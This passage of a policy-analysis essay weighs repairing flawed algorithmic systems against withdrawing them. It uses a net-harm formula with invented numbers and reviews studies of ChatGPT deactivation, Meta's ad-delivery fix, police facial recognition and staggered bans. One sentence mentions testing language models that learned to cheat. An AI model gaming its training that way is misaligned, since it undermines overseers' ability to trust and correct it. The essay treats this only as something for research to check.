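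O'Neill and colleagues describe a similar gap between safety researchers and post-growth economists, and ask each group to read the other's work. A joint project would probably achieve more. For example, interpretability researchers could work with welfare claimants to find out which factors determine a risk score, provided the claimants chose the questions and could use the answers to demand that the system be repaired or shut down.

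## How to measure repair against withdrawal

Welfare claimants who found out what drives a risk score would still have to decide whether to demand a better scoring system or none at all. If reformists and abolitionists agreed to judge by consequences, they could compare the harm that would remain after repairing the system with the harm that would remain after withdrawing it. The calculation below illustrates this comparison with invented numbers.

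Net harm after repair = *s* × [*h*(1−*r*) − *b*]

Net harm after withdrawal = *a* + *l*(*h* − *b*)

- ***h*** is the harm the system does at its present level of use, and ***b*** is the benefit.
- ***r*** is the share of the harm that the repair removes for good.
- ***s*** is the amount of use after the repair, divided by the amount before it.
- ***a*** is the net harm from the substitute, for the use that actually stops.
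- ***l*** is the leakage, the share of the old use that continues after a withdrawal.

Suppose *h* is 100 and *b* is 20, so the system does a net harm of 80 if left alone. The substitute does a net harm of 30, and a tenth of the old use leaks. Withdrawal then results in a net harm of 30 + 0.1 × 80 = 38. The table compares this with two repairs. A negative number means the system does more good than harm.

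| | Use stays the same (*s* = 1) | Use triples (*s* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair removes 60% of the harm | 20 | 60 |
| Repair removes 90% of the harm | −10 | −30 |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 38 |

The weaker repair beats withdrawal until use grows by a factor of 1.9. With the stronger repair, more use does more good than harm, because *r* is above 0.8, the point where the remaining harm equals the benefit. Entrenchment therefore counts against a repair only while the repaired system still does net harm. Extra years of use also count as growth, so if a city would have dropped a system after two years but keeps the repaired version for six, *s* is 3.

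People who argue about particular systems often disagree about the value of one of these variables. With Amsterdam's Smart Check, *a* was in question because the caseworkers who took over from it were biased too. Salib's case for risk scores depends on *b* being large, meaning that a court could safely release many prisoners.

### Where the sum fails

Subtracting *b* from *h* assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. If a face search returns stolen bicycles to twenty people and puts one innocent man in jail, the total may still favour using it, but the man has no reason to accept that. A court or legislature could instead prohibit certain harms whatever the benefit, then apply the sum to the remaining options. It would have to choose the limits carefully, because a rule against ever arresting an innocent person would also prohibit detective work done without software,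 which sometimes leads to the same mistake.

Harms to political power are hard to include in the sum. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reports that London police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time in May 2026. If this keeps some people away from the next protest, a count of false matches will not measure that effect, and a more accurate program might keep more people away. Surveys could measure part of the effect, but a government that can identify its critics may also gain influence over whether anyone conducts such surveys.

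For irreversible harms, the relevant measure is the chance that the disaster ever happens, because averages are useful only if people survive to learn from the bad outcomes. If each deployment independently has a chance *q* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one in *n* deployments is 1 − (1−*q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 0.1 per cent chance per deployment, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 deployments is about 63 per cent.

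A repair that cut *q* by nine-tenths would lower the total chance to about 10 per cent. But if it also led companies to deploy the system ten times as often, the total would return to 63 per cent. Growth is dangerous even when the average deployment does more good than harm, the opposite of the sum's result for a strong repair. A partial withdrawal would also leave some danger, since a ban that left 100 of the 1,000 deployments running would leave a chance of about 10 per cent.

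The calculation depends heavily on whether the deployments fail independently. If 1,000 copies of a model share every flaw and meet the same conditions, they will all fail or all be safe, so the total chance stays near 0.1 per cent, although a failure would happen in 1,000 places at once. Small chances are also hard to establish by testing. About 3,000 tests without a disaster would show only that *q* is probably below 0.1 per cent. To keep the total for 1,000 independent deployments under 1 per cent, *q* must be below about 0.001 per cent, and showing that would take about 300,000 tests without a disaster, all as realistic as actual use.

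### A study for each quantity

Where harms are reversible and people are willing to trade them off, researchers can measure most of what the sum needs.

| Quantity | Study | Result that favours repair | Result that favours withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and benefit (*h*, *b*) | Take the system away from a random group | People do worse without it | People do as well or better without it |
| Lasting repair (*r*) | Measure again after outside pressure ends | Most of the harm stays away | The harm returns |
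| Growth (*s*) | Track use before and after an audit | Use grows no faster, or the repaired system does net good | Use grows faster while the system still does net harm |
| Substitute (*a*) | Assign similar cases at random to the repaired system or its substitute | The substitute does more harm | The substitute does less harm |
| Leakage (*l*) | Compare places that impose a ban at different times | Most use continues | Most use stops |

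### Randomised withdrawal

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a proper withdrawal experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

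Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to the chatbot. Working time, mood and general well-being showed no significant change.

An abolitionist could cite this as a drawback of AI that users hadn't noticed. But Zhao and colleagues measured how long people worked, not how much they got done, so the experiment provides little evidence about *b*. They also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which left out those who value it most. Among those who finished the study, 81 per cent of the 14-day group complied fully. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14 per cent of the 14-day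 group, which could have distorted the comparison despite the researchers' adjustments. Zhao and colleagues recommend repair rather than abstention, and want developers to design assistants that encourage contact between people.

One person giving up AI is also different from everyone giving it up, because someone who stops alone can still ask a colleague who has a chatbot. A stronger trial would withdraw AI from whole workplaces chosen at random and record output and mistakes as well as hours.

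Researchers can also randomise who gets a system. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a random group of patients access to a health chatbot, which 17 per cent of them used. Differences in how doctors practised disappeared as soon as the experiment ended, and the researchers declined to say whether the overall effect on welfare was good or bad. This design measures what new users gain. An owner considering withdrawing a system also needs to know what established users would lose, which may be more because they have arranged their work around it.

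### Relapse after repair

A test on the day of a repair can't show how long the repair will last, so to measure *r*, researchers have to test again later, preferably after whoever forced the repair has stopped monitoring it. Meta's advertising system offers a good opportunity to do this. In 2022 the company settled a US government case alleging discrimination in which users saw housing ads. It then built a program that adjusts bids for advertising space until the mix of races and sexes in an ad's audience is close to the mix among the people who could have seen it.

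Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the repair from outside by running each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turned the repair on, and once unlabelled. They used ads for products such as golf and hair products, because Meta may reject a real housing ad that lacks the label. They measured skew as the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. In each of 18 comparisons by race, the skew was above 10 per cent without the repair and below 10 per cent with it.

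The repaired system also reached about 10 per cent fewer people on average, and each person reached cost advertisers 12 per cent more. A repair can therefore reduce *b* as well as *h*, which the simple sum leaves out. But the loss was avoidable, since a method that Imana and colleagues tried, splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group than Meta's repair did.

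Meta had voluntarily extended the repair to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets, but it had much less effect there. Without the repair, Black users accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of a hair-product ad's views. The housing label reduced this to 43 or 44 per cent, close to the estimated target of 42 per cent, but the job and credit labels reduced it only to between 55 and 60 per cent. This comparison used a single ad shown to three audiences, so it needs repeating with other ads.

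The Justice Department said that court oversight of the repair would last until 27 June 2026. Researchers could rerun the same pairs of ads now and every year after. If the skew in housing ads stays low, the repair has outlasted the pressure that produced it. If it rises towards the level of the job ads, *r* was smaller than the first audit suggested. Researchers should count people as well as views, because under the settlement's measure an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

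The equivalent for a language model is to retrain a corrected model or give it unfamiliar tasks, as researchers have done with filtered models and models that learned to cheat.

### Use before and after an audit

British police records offer a starting point for studying *s*. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested live facial recognition and found no statistically significant bias by race or sex, but only when the match threshold was 0.6 (the setting police use) or higher. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reports that police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and deployed camera vans at least 256 times, up from 63.

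This is what the entrenchment argument predicts, but police might have expanded their use anyway, because they could cite arrests and the Home Office was willing to pay for more vans. A better study would audit similar forces in random order and count their scans for a year before and after each result. If forces with a good result expanded faster than forces still waiting for an audit, the audit probably caused part of the growth. Researchers should also check whether bad results reduce use.

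The same records could test another assumption in the sum, that benefits grow in proportion to use. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports 962 arrests from more than three million scans in London in the year to September 2025, or roughly one arrest for every 3,000 scans. Statewatch gives 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, or one for every 39,000. The gap is so large that the two sources may have counted different things. But if arrests per scan really are falling, each additional scan adds less than the average benefit, and tripling use would not triple *b*.

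### Comparing a system with its substitute

Liu and colleagues discuss the "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning how an organisation would decide without a predictive model. Often it would rank people by fixed categories. Housing offices that allocate rent vouchers this way give priority to groups including people with local ties, people in poor health and people whom officials traditionally consider deserving. Ranking by category also serves particular aims and has its own biases, so researchers have to measure its harms as carefully as the model's.

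A good trial would randomly assign similar cases to a repaired score, a simple published rule or staff who decide alone, then track what happens to the people affected. The best existing models are the two American trials that randomised whether judges saw a risk score, though neither tested replacing the score with a simple rule. Where officials won't randomise every case, they can draw lots among people at the cut-off. Researchers evaluated an American programme for the unemployed this way, but the method gives little evidence about people far above or below the cut-off.

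Comparisons over time are easier to make but harder to interpret. A Kentucky law required judges to give more weight to a risk score and to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless they gave a reason. Judges became more lenient afterwards. White defendants initially gained 30 per cent more than Black defendants in the low-risk group and 62 per cent more in the moderate-risk group. As in New Jersey, the score came with a wider reform, so the comparison can't show what withdrawing the score alone would do.

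Records of past decisions also don't show what would have happened if the decision had been different. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. The US tax agency addressed this problem by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, including people it did not suspect. An agency considering withdrawal could investigate a small random sample while the old system is still running. It would then learn what both the system and its staff miss, but some people would be investigated without cause.

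The substitute need not rank people. Liu and colleagues cite research, including a case study of German unemployment services, which found that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than choosing recipients more accurately. A fair trial of withdrawal could therefore include a group for which the money saved on the system pays for extra help.

### Staggered bans

The most careful measurement of leakage concerns a different technology, pornography websites. Since 2023, laws in 25 American states have begun requiring these sites to verify users' ages, and Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking access in most of those states. The laws took effect at different times, so *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) could compare people in each newly restricted state with people in states where access had not changed. The study used browsing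 records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans, which showed visits even when someone used a VPN to hide their location.

About half of the time people had spent on the 25 most popular sites was on sites that ignored the laws. For the sites that complied, Brown and colleagues divided the earlier viewing time as follows:

- 59 per cent continued, mostly through VPNs.
- 21 per cent moved to sites that ignored the laws.
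- 21 per cent stopped.

The first figure corresponds to *l* and the second is part of what determines *a*. Many studies of bans mix the two. Someone who judged the laws by Pornhub's traffic alone would have overestimated their effect, because total viewing fell by only about 10 per cent. The panel included only adults and missed private browsing, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone was better off.

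Leakage can also change quickly. Australia barred under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban after four months, but only about 5 per cent two months later. Teenagers said they would comply only if two-thirds of their peers did. Another team, whose work Switzer describes, surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it began, comparing those just under the age limit with those just over it. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

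In the invented example, 95 per cent leakage would leave a net harm of about 78 after withdrawal, almost as much as the 80 from doing nothing. But leakage from a website ban is a poor guide to other withdrawals. A teenager can get around an age check in minutes, while a welfare office can't easily keep using a score after its supplier has shut it down.

The closest AI example is Italy's short ban on ChatGPT in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italian software developers with developers in Austria and France. For two working days, Italian developers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely to release software, but then their release rate recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block increased. Other measures of those developers' output did not change significantly, and developers without an organisation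 showed no clear effect. ChatGPT was a few months old at the time, so a ban today could disrupt work more. A staggered ban on an AI product would give better evidence if researchers recorded use of the banned product, use of its rivals, and harm to people for at least a year.

### Disputes about legitimacy and consent

Even perfect data would not settle some disagreements. After a court upheld London's use of live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, cited more than 2,100 arrests and only 12 false alerts among over three million faces in a year. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British privacy group, had already objected to police scanning three million people at all. The group and the police cite about the same number of scans, and a lower error rate would not resolve their disagreement.

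BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in an earlier annual report involved Black people. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether chance is a good explanation depends partly on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the alerts were independent and half of those people were Black, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about one time in 18. If a quarter were Black, it would be about one time in 2,400. An estimate of that share would make the police's claim much easier to check.

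One way to sort disputes is to ask each side what result would change its mind. If none would, the dispute is probably about legitimacy. The table separates questions that often appear together.

| Question of fact | Question of legitimacy or consent |
|---|---|
| How many innocent people does a face search flag? | May police search people they do not suspect? |
| Would a risk score detain fewer people than judges do? | May a court detain someone for a crime they might commit? |
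| Does a chatbot make its users lonelier? | Who decides whether an adult may take that risk? |
| How likely is an advanced AI system to cause a disaster? | Who may accept that risk on everyone's behalf? |

Researchers can still gather facts relevant to the right-hand column, such as whether people know about a system, whether they can avoid it, and what they would choose after hearing both sides. But a majority in favour of face scanning would not show that the minority had consented to it. Choosing the units in the sum is also partly a moral decision, because two people with the same data can disagree about how many needless investigations are as bad as one wrongful arrest.

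The studies can raise the same problem. Zhao and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers, while a welfare claimant in a trial of a risk score may be unable to refuse without losing benefits. Someone who thinks the state has no right to score claimants can reasonably object to a trial that scores half of them. Before collecting any data, the agency could agree with claimants' representatives on which harms are unacceptable, how to weigh the rest, and what result would end use of the system. The agreement would count as consent only if the claimants also had the power to stop the trial.
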